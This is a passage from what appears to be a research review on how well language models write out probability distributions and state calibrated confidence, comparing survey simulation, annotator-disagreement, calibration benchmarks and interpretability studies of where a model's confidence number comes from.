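Lists were between 9% and 44% less accurate than written probabilities. Meister and colleagues note that 30 random draws from the correct distribution would still be a distance of 0.115 from it. But a model that plans its list can do better than random draws, since 30 letters are enough to represent most percentages closely, so the list's length may explain only a small part of the difference.

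Each score in the table averages results from two kinds of prompt, one that only named the group and one that also gave the group's real answer distributions for the five most similar questions. These examples made the lists more accurate for every model except GPT-3.5, but they partly bring back the copying problem, because a model can copy the numbers from a similar question.

When the prompt named only the group, the models relied on stereotypes. On average, the simulated Democrats had a 13% chance of being "very unlikely" to read a book and a 25% chance of being "very likely" to read it, compared with 33% and 12% for real Democrats. The examples reduced these errors considerably. Models were harder to steer towards a group's opinions on books than on politics.

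Meister and colleagues asked people to estimate the same distributions for the American survey and the books. The human estimates had an average distance of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 and 0.219 for Opus. Human estimates are a weak standard of comparison, since people are poor at guessing what their political opponents think. Few social scientists would replace a survey with other respondents' guesses, and the best models were only slightly better than those guesses.

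*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses written probabilities to represent a model's opinions and cites the benchmark as its reason.

### Probabilities for each simulated person

A model can also write probabilities for one persona at a time. In the two-party example, it would write 60/40 for each Democrat and 55/45 for each Republican, and the average would be exactly right. Comparing these averages with single choices by the same personas removes the problem in Jang and colleagues' test.

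*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) includes this comparison in a study with 32 million simulated responses. The study tested eight ways of getting an answer from ten open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Three of its four surveys were about voting, in the American election of 2016 and the German elections of 2017 and 2025. It compared the results with real respondents' answers in subgroups, such as women or people from one state.

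The table shows how much two methods changed the average TV distance compared with having each persona choose one option. Negative numbers are improvements. The figures come from a regression that adjusts for the model and for how the prompt listed the options.

| Survey | Probabilities for each persona | One choice after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2016 | −0.073 | +0.016 |
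| Germany, 2017 | −0.054 | −0.032 |
| Germany, 2025 | −0.009 | −0.025 |

Having the model write out probabilities clearly helped in the first two surveys. It also did best on the fourth survey, about social change in America, where Ahnert and colleagues used a different distance measure. On the 2025 election it barely helped, and single choices after reasoning were slightly more accurate. The best method there was to have the model answer freely and then convert its answer into probabilities. The significance tests compare each method with token probabilities, so they don't show whether the small differences between the other methods are due to chance.

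The 2025 election also helps test a second version of the copying objection, that a model might describe an old survey well because it read the published results in training. Ahnert and colleagues consider this unlikely for the 2025 survey, because its fieldwork took place after the training data for the Llama and OLMo models had appeared. Written probabilities were still much more accurate than token probabilities on this survey, by about 0.30. But their advantage over single choices nearly disappeared, and one election is too little evidence to say why.

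Ahnert and colleagues compared each persona's answer with that of the real person it described. When the model wrote a distribution, they used the option with the highest probability as its answer. Having the model choose one option directly scored slightly higher in all four surveys. This fits the task, since predicting one person requires the most likely answer rather than the whole distribution needed to predict a group.

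Even a perfect model could not predict everyone from such descriptions. The American survey included a strong Democrat from California who voted for Trump and an extremely conservative Republican from Texas who voted for Clinton. Written probabilities can assign some chance to such votes, but a persona that always gives its most likely answer cannot represent them.

Pooled answers can work well when the personas contain more information. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) reports that personas grounded in people's survey data closely reproduced the overall distribution of answers to new questions from the same surveys. The more a persona narrows down the answer, the less spread the model has to produce on its own. The study does not compare pooled answers with written probabilities, so it doesn't show which would have been better.

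### When people disagree about a label

People hired to label text often disagree, for instance about whether a post is hate speech. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan et al., 2025) tested whether models could predict what share of people would apply a label. It used five datasets covering hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot responses.

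In one method, the model wrote the share. In the other, it named a label in ten separate calls, and the researchers counted the labels. They compared the methods in 120 settings, which varied the model's size, the dataset, the type of reasoning and whether the prompt contained examples. On randomly chosen items, the written share was closer to the human share in 92.5% of settings. The figure was 98.3% on items where people disagreed strongly.

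Sampling was better at identifying the majority label than writing out the distribution, which did better in only 28.3% of settings. Sampling is therefore probably the better choice for someone who wants a single label for each post, even though writing out the distribution predicts disagreement better.

The test put sampling at a disadvantage, however, because the models were prompted for the most likely human label rather than the label a randomly chosen person would give. If 60% of people call a post hateful, a model that follows this instruction perfectly will output "hateful" in all ten calls. The results show that repeated best guesses are a poor measure of disagreement, but they provide little evidence about how well the models could have sampled if prompted to.

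The written shares were not very accurate either. On the items with strong disagreement, between a third and a half of the labellers disagreed with the majority, so always answering 50% would be off by at most 17 percentage points. The models' average error was 19 to 29 points, depending on the dataset and prompt. The models were not told that Ni and colleagues had selected these items for disagreement, but with errors this large, being more accurate than sampling is a modest achievement.

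Post-training also affected the written shares. Ni and colleagues compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models from DeepSeek's R1 series built on the same base models. On the items with strong disagreement, the reasoning models did better in only 18% of 50 settings, and forcing them to reason for longer rarely helped. But asking the chat models to reason step by step improved their estimates in 70% of settings, so reasoning alone does not explain the problem.

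In 40 sampled items on which two DeepSeek models disagreed, the reasoning model usually focused on the labelling guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way. The chat model focused more on differences between people. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on maths and code, where each problem has one right answer, encourages the first approach. If so, post-training can damage a model's descriptions as well as its samples.

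### When the model has to calculate

Written probabilities fail most clearly in Qwen2.5 1.5B, the small chat model that did badly on a biased coin. Arabi and colleagues first asked it to identify distributions. In one prompt, they described repeated trials with a 0.551 chance of success and asked the model to name the distribution of the number of trials up to the first success and give its parameter. The correct answer is a geometric distribution with *p* = 0.551. For five families of distributions, the model gave the right name and parameters for 90% to 100% of the targets.

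The prompt already contained the 0.551, so the model only had to supply the word "geometric" and copy the number. Arabi and colleagues nevertheless treat its answer as evidence that the model knows the target.

In another test, the model had to list five outcomes with their probabilities, and it did badly. The lists that a program could read had a median TV distance of 0.71 from the target. With one list per target, most lists were unreadable. Under one standard prompt, the model gave every outcome a probability of zero for 46 of the 100 targets and listed only impossible outcomes for another 14. Drawing answers from these lists was much less accurate than sampling from the model directly.

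Telling the model which outcomes were possible and pooling ten lists for each target gave the best result, a median excess TV of 0.52, compared with 0.59 for direct sampling.

The two tests require different skills. One family in the second test was the highest roll of several dice. For three four-sided dice, the probability that the highest roll is *x* is

$$P(x) = \left(\frac{x}{4}\right)^3 - \left(\frac{x-1}{4}\right)^3.$$

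This gives 1.6%, 10.9%, 29.7% and 57.8% for 1, 2, 3 and 4. A model can recognise the distribution and copy the numbers 3 and 4 from the prompt, but still fail to work out these percentages. The tests also shared at most one family, so the result doesn't show that the model could name a distribution but failed to write its probabilities.

Some of the error also comes from the limit of five outcomes. If a target has ten equally likely outcomes, even the best list of five has a TV distance of 0.50.

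### Size or task?

Arabi and colleagues limit their conclusion about written lists to models of this size. They note that Zhang and colleagues, who developed the prompting method behind these lists, used much larger models and found that the method's benefits grew with model size. Small models also have more trouble with the format. In Jang and colleagues' survey test, Qwen2.5 7B returned a usable distribution for only 82 of the 100 questions.

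But size matters less on some tasks. On the Pew questions, Qwen3 8B's descriptions had a distance of 0.24, close to GPT-4o's 0.22. Ni and colleagues tested models from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Larger models predicted the majority label better in 87% of comparisons, but on items with strong disagreement they predicted the shares better in only 57%.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast between these studies. Copying 70/30 from a prompt is easy even for an 8-billion-parameter model. Describing a survey requires rough knowledge of what people think, which a model can pick up from text, and an error of a few percentage points matters little. Writing out the probabilities for three dice requires exact arithmetic. Arabi and colleagues tested written lists only on the 1.5B model, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of model size from the difficulty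 of the calculation. Giving the same dice problems to larger models, with and without room to show their working, would help separate the two.

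## When a model states its confidence in an answer, how often is it right?

Chat models are usually right less often than their stated confidence implies. Many state about 90% confidence whether the questions are easy or hard, so they look well calibrated on sets of questions they mostly get right and badly overconfident on harder ones. Some recent models lower their confidence when they are likely to be wrong, but often not by enough.

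### Calibration and discrimination

A model that states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is calibrated but uninformative. It lacks discrimination, the tendency to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The table shows three ways a model could state its confidence on the same 100 answers, 70 of which are right.

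| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right) and 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

A model that says 99% when it is right and 98% when it is wrong is badly overconfident in its wrong answers, but a user who noticed the pattern could avoid them by accepting only the answers at 99%. Rescaling the stated confidences can fix poor calibration, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model says 70% every time.

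### Three early studies

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence. They measured its accuracy on each type of arithmetic problem, then used that accuracy as the target confidence for every answer of that type. If GPT-3 got 61% of one kind of subtraction problem right, the target for each of those answers was 61%, even when the answer was wrong.

"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on other kinds. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime below 208, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better). The probabilities it gave to its answers scored 0.374, and a constant confidence chosen on the training problems scored 0.341. GPT-3 was still underconfident on these questions because it got far more of them right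 than it had in training. On multiplication and division, its stated confidence scored 0.155, no better than the constant (0.153) and worse than its answer probabilities (0.104).

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested chat models without any extra training. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ (science exams), and all 817 from TruthfulQA. One prompt asked for a single guess and the probability that it was correct. Another asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the guess to which the model gave the highest probability. For comparison, they asked each question ten times and took the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the model's sampled confidence.

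The table gives the calibration error for two of the five models. Tian and colleagues squared the gap in each bin, so these numbers cannot be compared with ECEs from other studies.

| Model and questions | Sampled confidence | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
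| Claude 1, TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Claude 1, SciQ | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 1, TruthfulQA | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |

GPT-4's stated confidence was better calibrated than its samples on all three sets. When asked for one guess, Claude 1's stated confidence was better only on TriviaQA. Asking for four guesses helped a lot on the two sets where the errors were larger. Tian and colleagues took this idea from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives.

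The improvement was mostly in calibration. Tian and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the models' most confident answers. With one guess, GPT-4's score on this measure hardly changed on TriviaQA and SciQ, and Claude 1's fell on both.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They tested five models, including GPT-4, mainly on reasoning tasks such as arithmetic, counting objects and professional law. When simply asked for an answer and a confidence level, the models mostly stated between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. On the maths problems in GSM8K, their accuracy was far below their stated confidence. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models may be imitating how people talk about confidence.

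These conclusions differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Tian and colleagues asked whether stated confidence is better than sampled confidence, while Xiong and colleagues asked whether it matches accuracy. Suppose a chat model gives the same answer in all ten calls, states 90%, and is right on 60% of such questions. Its stated confidence is closer to its accuracy than its sampled confidence of 100%, but still 30 points too high.

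The studies also used different questions, and overconfidence causes less calibration error on easy ones. GPT-4's best result was on TriviaQA, which was easy for it. Tian and colleagues, too, found GPT-4's stated confidence poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA. Lin and colleagues' more favourable result on questions with several answers came from a model they had trained for the task.

### Two measurements on SimpleQA

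*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions with short answers, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. The paper also measured stated and sampled confidence in four OpenAI models.

To measure stated confidence, the researchers prompted the model for its "best guess and a confidence score between 0% to 100%". To measure sampled confidence, they sent the same prompt 100 times at temperature 1 and counted how often the most common answer appeared. They then compared each measure with accuracy.

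Accuracy rose with both stated confidence and the frequency of the most common answer. But all four models stated much higher confidence than their accuracy justified. Frequency was a better guide for o1-preview, a model that reasons before it answers. Its most common answer was right about as often as it appeared. On both measures, o1-preview was better calibrated than the smaller o1-mini, and GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini.

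The way Wei and colleagues grouped answers may have made the sampled measure look better than it is. They counted two answers as the same only if the text matched, so "Lake Erie" and "Erie" would count as different. This lowers the measured frequency of an answer and can hide overconfidence.

The choice of questions probably made both measures look worse. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. Such a filter can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong. A test made up of those 100 questions and 100 that it got right will show 50% accuracy at 90% confidence. But this can't explain why o1-preview's two measures differed, since both used the same questions.

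*Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) repeated the stated-confidence test with questions in Chinese. Every model was overconfident when it stated a confidence above 50%. Calibration improved with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) used the same prompt on questions selected for a study of hallucination, and models from several families stated high confidence in wrong answers. When a model said that it didn't know, its stated confidence was almost always near zero, so the number added little information.

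### Eighty models on one test

Tao and colleagues compared 80 models on MMLU-Pro. They prompted each model for a short explanation, then the letter of its answer, then a confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.148 | 0.767 | 0.915 | 0.504 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.421 | 0.498 | 0.919 | 0.525 |
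| GPT-4o | 0.726 | 0.208 | 0.934 | 0.706 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.176 | 0.967 | 0.748 |
| Grok 3 | 0.774 | 0.081 | 0.855 | 0.790 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.846 | 0.055 | 0.901 | 0.776 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 0.915 | 0.075 | 0.990 | 0.578 |

A model's average confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE) if it is overconfident in every bin, and is lower than that sum otherwise. The sums suggest that Gemma 2B's stated confidence averaged about 90% and GPT-4.1's only slightly more, although Gemma 2B got 15% of the questions right and GPT-4.1 got 79%. Much of GPT-4.1's better calibration therefore came from its higher accuracy.

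Grok 3 and Phi-4 Reasoning had similar ECEs but very different AUROCs. Phi-4 Reasoning was well calibrated mainly because it was nearly always confident and nearly always right, but its confidence did little to help identify its mistakes.

Tao and colleagues conclude that reasoning models estimate their uncertainty better, even without higher accuracy. But their results for Qwen3, whose reasoning can be turned on or off, suggest that the improvement in calibration did depend on higher accuracy. With reasoning on, the 30-billion-parameter model's ECE fell from 0.264 to 0.068, while its accuracy rose from 0.662 to 0.861. The sum of the two barely changed, from 0.926 to 0.929, so the model probably stated about the same confidence as before and got more answers right. Its discrimination did improve, from an AUROC of 0.733 to 0.794.

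Tao and colleagues also had another model, Llama 4 Maverick, rate how confident each response sounded, based on phrases such as "probably". On average, these ratings were better calibrated than the stated numbers and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For small models, part of this advantage arose because the judge gave low ratings to responses that did not follow the prompt's instructions, and many of those were wrong. They also had to drop 17% of responses on average because a program could not extract an answer or a confidence level.

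A further test used seven sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning mode off, and measured how often ten extra responses to each question agreed with the original answer. Agreement was better calibrated than stated confidence at every size, and it was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For the 32-billion-parameter model, agreement had an expected calibration error of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.228 and 0.689 for stated confidence.

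This is the reverse of what Tian and colleagues found for GPT-4. One likely reason is that Tao and colleagues' prompt asked for an explanation before the answer, so responses could reason differently and reach different answers. Tian and colleagues asked for only a guess when they sampled, which gives a collapsed model little room to vary. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) also found that nine reasoning models tended to be right more often when their repeated answers agreed.

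### Reasoning before stating a confidence

The advantage of sampling many answers over writing one number could come from the extra computation it uses. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on 270 questions. They controlled how long the model reasoned before it gave an answer and its confidence. If it stopped early, they added "Wait" and had it continue.

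With no reasoning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.85. On maths problems, some of this gain could come from solving the problem properly, but about 200 tokens of reasoning also raised the AUROC on factual questions from 0.66 to 0.84, even though reasoning hardly changed the model's accuracy on them.

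The comparison method, semantic entropy, groups ten sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. With a similar number of tokens, it reached 0.89 on the factual questions and had a larger lead on maths, with 0.86 against 0.73.

Podolak and Verma argue that reasoning helps because the model writes down alternatives and can then judge how strongly it favours one of them. In their example, a model asked where Charles Babbage was born considers Cambridge and London before answering. To test this explanation, they gave only the written reasoning to GPT-4o mini and had it predict the answer. The entropy of GPT-4o mini's predictions identified wrong answers almost as well as the original model's own confidence, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.85.

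This result fits their explanation but doesn't establish it. The prompt told DeepSeek to think about its confidence as well as its answer, so the reasoning contained remarks such as "I'm pretty confident about that". GPT-4o mini could have relied on these remarks instead of the alternatives. The correlation between GPT-4o mini's entropy and DeepSeek's stated confidence was also only 0.57 in magnitude, so the two often ranked the answers differently.

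DeepSeek remained overconfident even when its stated confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, it stated about 80% confidence on average for its wrong answers and about 95% for its right ones. In earlier tests by Tian and colleagues, having GPT-3.5 write one sentence of explanation before it answered did not improve calibration. GPT-3.5 had no training in long reasoning, and one sentence leaves little room to consider alternatives.

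### Figures from 2026

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known books, and facts the models had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The prompt asked for an option and the probability that it was correct, and noted that a random guess corresponds to 25%.

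Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort. A person who had internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

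Because the Brier score also rewards accuracy, a model could do well by being right often. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence in every answer, it would have scored about 0.143. Its actual score was better, at 0.103, so its stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

Two other papers report stated confidence on harder reasoning and knowledge questions. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) used SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), BBEH (reasoning puzzles) and OlympiadBench (competition problems). *When Words Fall Short* (2026) averaged results over three sets of maths problems.

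| Model | Questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Three hard sets | 0.076 to 0.222 | 0.66 to 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Three hard sets | 0.087 to 0.316 | 0.67 to 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Three hard sets | 0.025 to 0.075 | 0.67 to 0.85 |
| GPT-5 mini | Maths | 0.181 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Maths | 0.300 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Maths | 0.136 | 0.69 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much better calibrated than the other two models on the hard sets, but its average discrimination was about the same as theirs. On the maths problems, all three models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

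The largest errors come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Scale Labs, which publishes results for it, calculates a calibration error from each model's own stated confidence. This is a root-mean-square error, meaning that it squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root. It gives extra weight to large gaps and is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists these figures from February 2026:

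| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% |

No single figure describes how well calibrated a model is, because the same model can be underconfident on some questions and overconfident on others. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in ConfidenceBench, but a calibration error of 46% with an accuracy of 34% implies severe overconfidence. A model can easily recognise that it doesn't know the colour of a kiosk in Madrid, but noticing a subtle mistake in an expert-level problem is much harder.

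Some of the overconfidence on Humanity's Last Exam may come from errors in the test. The same article describes an investigation by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which suggested that around 30% of the official answers to the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. When the official answer is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer is marked wrong and counts as overconfident.

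The February figures are also out of date for the strongest models. Claude Fable 5 has an accuracy of 55.5% in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* results. Even if it stated 100% confidence on every question, its calibration error would be about 44.5%, slightly lower than any in the table.

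## Does a stated distribution report what is inside the model?

A model could arrive at a stated probability in at least three ways, and good calibration alone doesn't show which one it used.

The stated number might come from the model's own answer distribution. If so, the collapsed model in the earlier example, which answers A in 99 of 100 calls although the evidence favours A by only 70 to 30, would state 99% for A.

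The model might instead evaluate the answer from scratch, much as it would grade someone else's answer. In the same example, an evaluation could produce 70%, because it depends on the evidence for A and not on how often the model outputs A.

The model might instead imitate the numbers in its training text. If confident answers there usually come with "90%", it can write "90%" after any confident answer. The number need not depend on the evidence or the model's other answers.

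A real model may mix all three. To separate them, researchers compare the distribution a model states with its samples, or change the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) and check whether the stated confidence changes too.

### Testing a summary against 50 samples

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), in *SelfReflect*, tested whether models can describe their whole answer distribution in words. They call a summary ideal if it carries as much information about the model's next response as a batch of earlier responses does. If *A*<sub>1:N</sub> is the batch, *S* the summary and *B* a further response, this means

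$$I(A_{1:N};\,B) = I(S;\,B),$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

A fill-in-the-blank test measures how close a summary comes to the ideal. The model answers a question 50 times and also produces a summary. The researchers then blank out one word in a further response. A second model, the judge, guesses the missing word twice, once after reading the 50 responses and once after reading only the summary. If the summary is ideal, the judge gives every word the same probability both times.

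In one example, the question is who the first Australian prime minister was, and the blank follows the name "Edmund". After reading the summary, the judge gives "Barton" 70% and "Deakin" 28%. After reading the 50 responses, it gives them 78% and 18%. The SelfReflect score is the distance between two such distributions, averaged over the words of 50 further responses to each question. Lower scores are better.

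The score can detect small faults. Kirchhof and colleagues compared complete summaries with accurate ones that left out some possibilities and details, and the score ranked the complete summary as better in 93% of pairs. A language model that graded the summaries directly did so in only 47%. The score also matched people's preferences between summaries almost as well as people's preferences matched each other.

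### Prompted summaries and sampled summaries

Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 chat models on 3,000 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They compared a baseline, the greedy answer, with three ways of producing a summary. One prompt asked the model to summarise all possible answers, and another had it reason about the possibilities first. The third method gave the model 10 or 20 of its own sampled answers to summarise. The table shows five of the models, with scores multiplied by 1,000.

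| Model | Questions on which all samples agreed | Greedy answer | Prompted summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36% | 96 | 99 | 101 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Phi 4 14B | 36% | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Prompting for a summary did not reliably beat the greedy answer. Summaries written after reasoning were worse than the greedy answer for 13 of the 16 models without built-in reasoning, and at most 2 points better for the other three. Summaries of 20 samples were better for 15 of the same 16 models and about equal for the smallest.

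The four reasoning models did no better. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 scored 96 with a greedy answer, 108 when it reasoned and wrote a summary, and 90 when it summarised 20 samples.

The models could write good summaries of their answers when given samples of them. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5 72B scored 88 when summarising its own answers, and people summarising the same answers scored 90. The difficulty was therefore in finding out what the answers would be, which a readout would supply.

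Kirchhof and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on 10,000 summaries written from samples. Supervised fine-tuning improved the model's scores on the training questions but not on new ones. The model had apparently memorised the summaries without learning a general way to predict its own answers.

The differences between methods are small compared with the scores themselves, and Kirchhof and colleagues note that a score means little without a baseline. But the pattern holds across model families and sizes, and it is hard to explain if the stated distribution is a readout of the whole distribution inside the model.

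### Invented uncertainty, or hidden uncertainty?

To see how the summaries went wrong, Kirchhof and colleagues checked whether each summary Qwen2.5 72B wrote after reasoning gave one answer or several. They did the same for the samples.

| | Summary gives one answer | Summary gives several |
|---|---|---|
| Samples all agree | 18% | 36% |
| Samples disagree | 7% | 39% |

On 36% of the questions, the summary listed alternatives that did not appear in the samples. The model listed several answers on 67% of the questions with unanimous samples (36 of 54) and 85% of the others (39 of 46), so the summaries contained some information about the spread of the samples, but not much.

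This uncertainty counts as invented only when compared with the samples. If the model has collapsed onto one answer, a summary that mentions other answers may describe the evidence better than the samples do. The SelfReflect score still counts such a summary as an error, because Kirchhof and colleagues wanted to measure faithfulness to the samples, not truth.

Gemma 3 27B always gave the same answer on 71% of questions, and for those questions the best possible summary under this test is that answer alone. Sampling before summarising cannot help there, because the samples contain no alternatives to summarise. This collapse also makes the greedy answer a strong baseline, which helps explain why Gemma's prompted summaries did so badly.

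The alternatives that Qwen2.5 72B listed without help were probably less useful than those in its samples. On Natural Questions, 71.3% of its greedy answers contained the right answer, compared with 74.1% of its summaries after reasoning and 76.0% of its summaries of samples. A text that lists more answers has more chances to include the right one, but the summaries of samples did better even though they tended to be shorter than those written after reasoning.

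The wording of the prompt may also matter. A request for all possible answers can lead a model to list answers it would never give itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) avoids this problem in a test with ethical dilemmas by telling the model to "predict exactly what that future version of yourself will conclude" and to give a probability for each of two actions.

### Does a model predict itself better than others do?

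If a model's reports are based on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match another model's. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) applied this test to models without extra training. It compared their judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities they assigned to the text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

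Results are mixed for models trained to predict their own behaviour. Binder and colleagues found that such models predicted themselves better than other models trained on the same facts about them did, which suggests that they have access to information an outsider lacks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, using claims about how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. A model trained on claims about the other did as well as the other did when trained on claims about itself.

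Even a clear advantage would not prove that a model inspects its own processing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned concepts, which can help it predict its behaviour without being aware of how it produces an answer. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiment, adapters on base models learned to predict the models' direct answers, but they were trained for that purpose and did not write reports.

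### Where a confidence number comes from

A model could still have some internal basis for a single confidence number, even if it can't describe its whole distribution. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B produces this number, mainly on TriviaQA. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and a request to rate its confidence. It ended with a colon, after which the model wrote its rating.

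A language model can use only earlier text when it processes a token, so at the line break Gemma had not yet seen the request for its confidence. If Gemma computes confidence only on request, the line break should contain no confidence signal, but if it does so automatically, the signal might already be there. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with several interventions.

The steering experiment used the difference between the average activations for high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding this difference at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35, which suggests that the signal reaches the colon later. Steering the token just after the line break had no effect.

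The patching experiment replaced the activations for the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which removed the information about what the answer was. Gemma's stated confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations in a single layer, only at the line break, brought back part of the confidence. Removing the information only at the line break partly disrupted the ratings.

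These results could arise if the line break stored the answer itself and the model computed its confidence later. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues swapped the line break's activations between questions. Replacing a high-confidence question's activations with those from a low-confidence question lowered the confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had a much weaker effect. The line break therefore carries information about confidence that transfers to a different question and answer.

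The last experiment blocked attention, the mechanism by which one token draws information from earlier ones. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking it from the colon to the line break changed up to 21%. Blocking it from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, with the effect in earlier layers. So the signal seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

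The route was visible only with a short prompt. With a longer one, blocking attention from the colon to the line break had no effect, probably because the information also passed through the tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues describe stored confidence as the dominant mechanism in their tests, but not necessarily the only one. They found similar evidence in Qwen2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. In Magistral, removing the signal at the line break did little, apparently because the written reasoning also contained copies of it.

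### More than token probabilities

The stored signal appears to contain more than a record of how probable the answer's tokens were. A probe on the line break's activations explained 38.0% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10.0%.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. Steering, patching and removing information at the token just before the answer had no effect on stated confidence, which also supports this conclusion. The activations at that token determine the answer's first token, so we might expect a readout of the answer distribution to use them.

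Despite the extra information, stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the average log probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. The token probabilities describe only one wording of one answer. Kumaran and colleagues did not compare the stored signal with the share of repeated samples that gave the same answer, so the TriviaQA results don't rule out that the signal partly depends on that share.

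The experiments also don't show that a model has a whole distribution to report. They concern one number for one answer that is already in the text. If Gemma has stored a confidence of 70% in Paris, that doesn't determine how the remaining 30% should be divided between Toulouse and Marseille. To write a full distribution, the model would have to think of the alternatives, evaluate each one and make the probabilities add up to 100%. It might repeat the same kind of evaluation for each candidate, but the experiments did not test that.

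### Accuracy signals that the number leaves out

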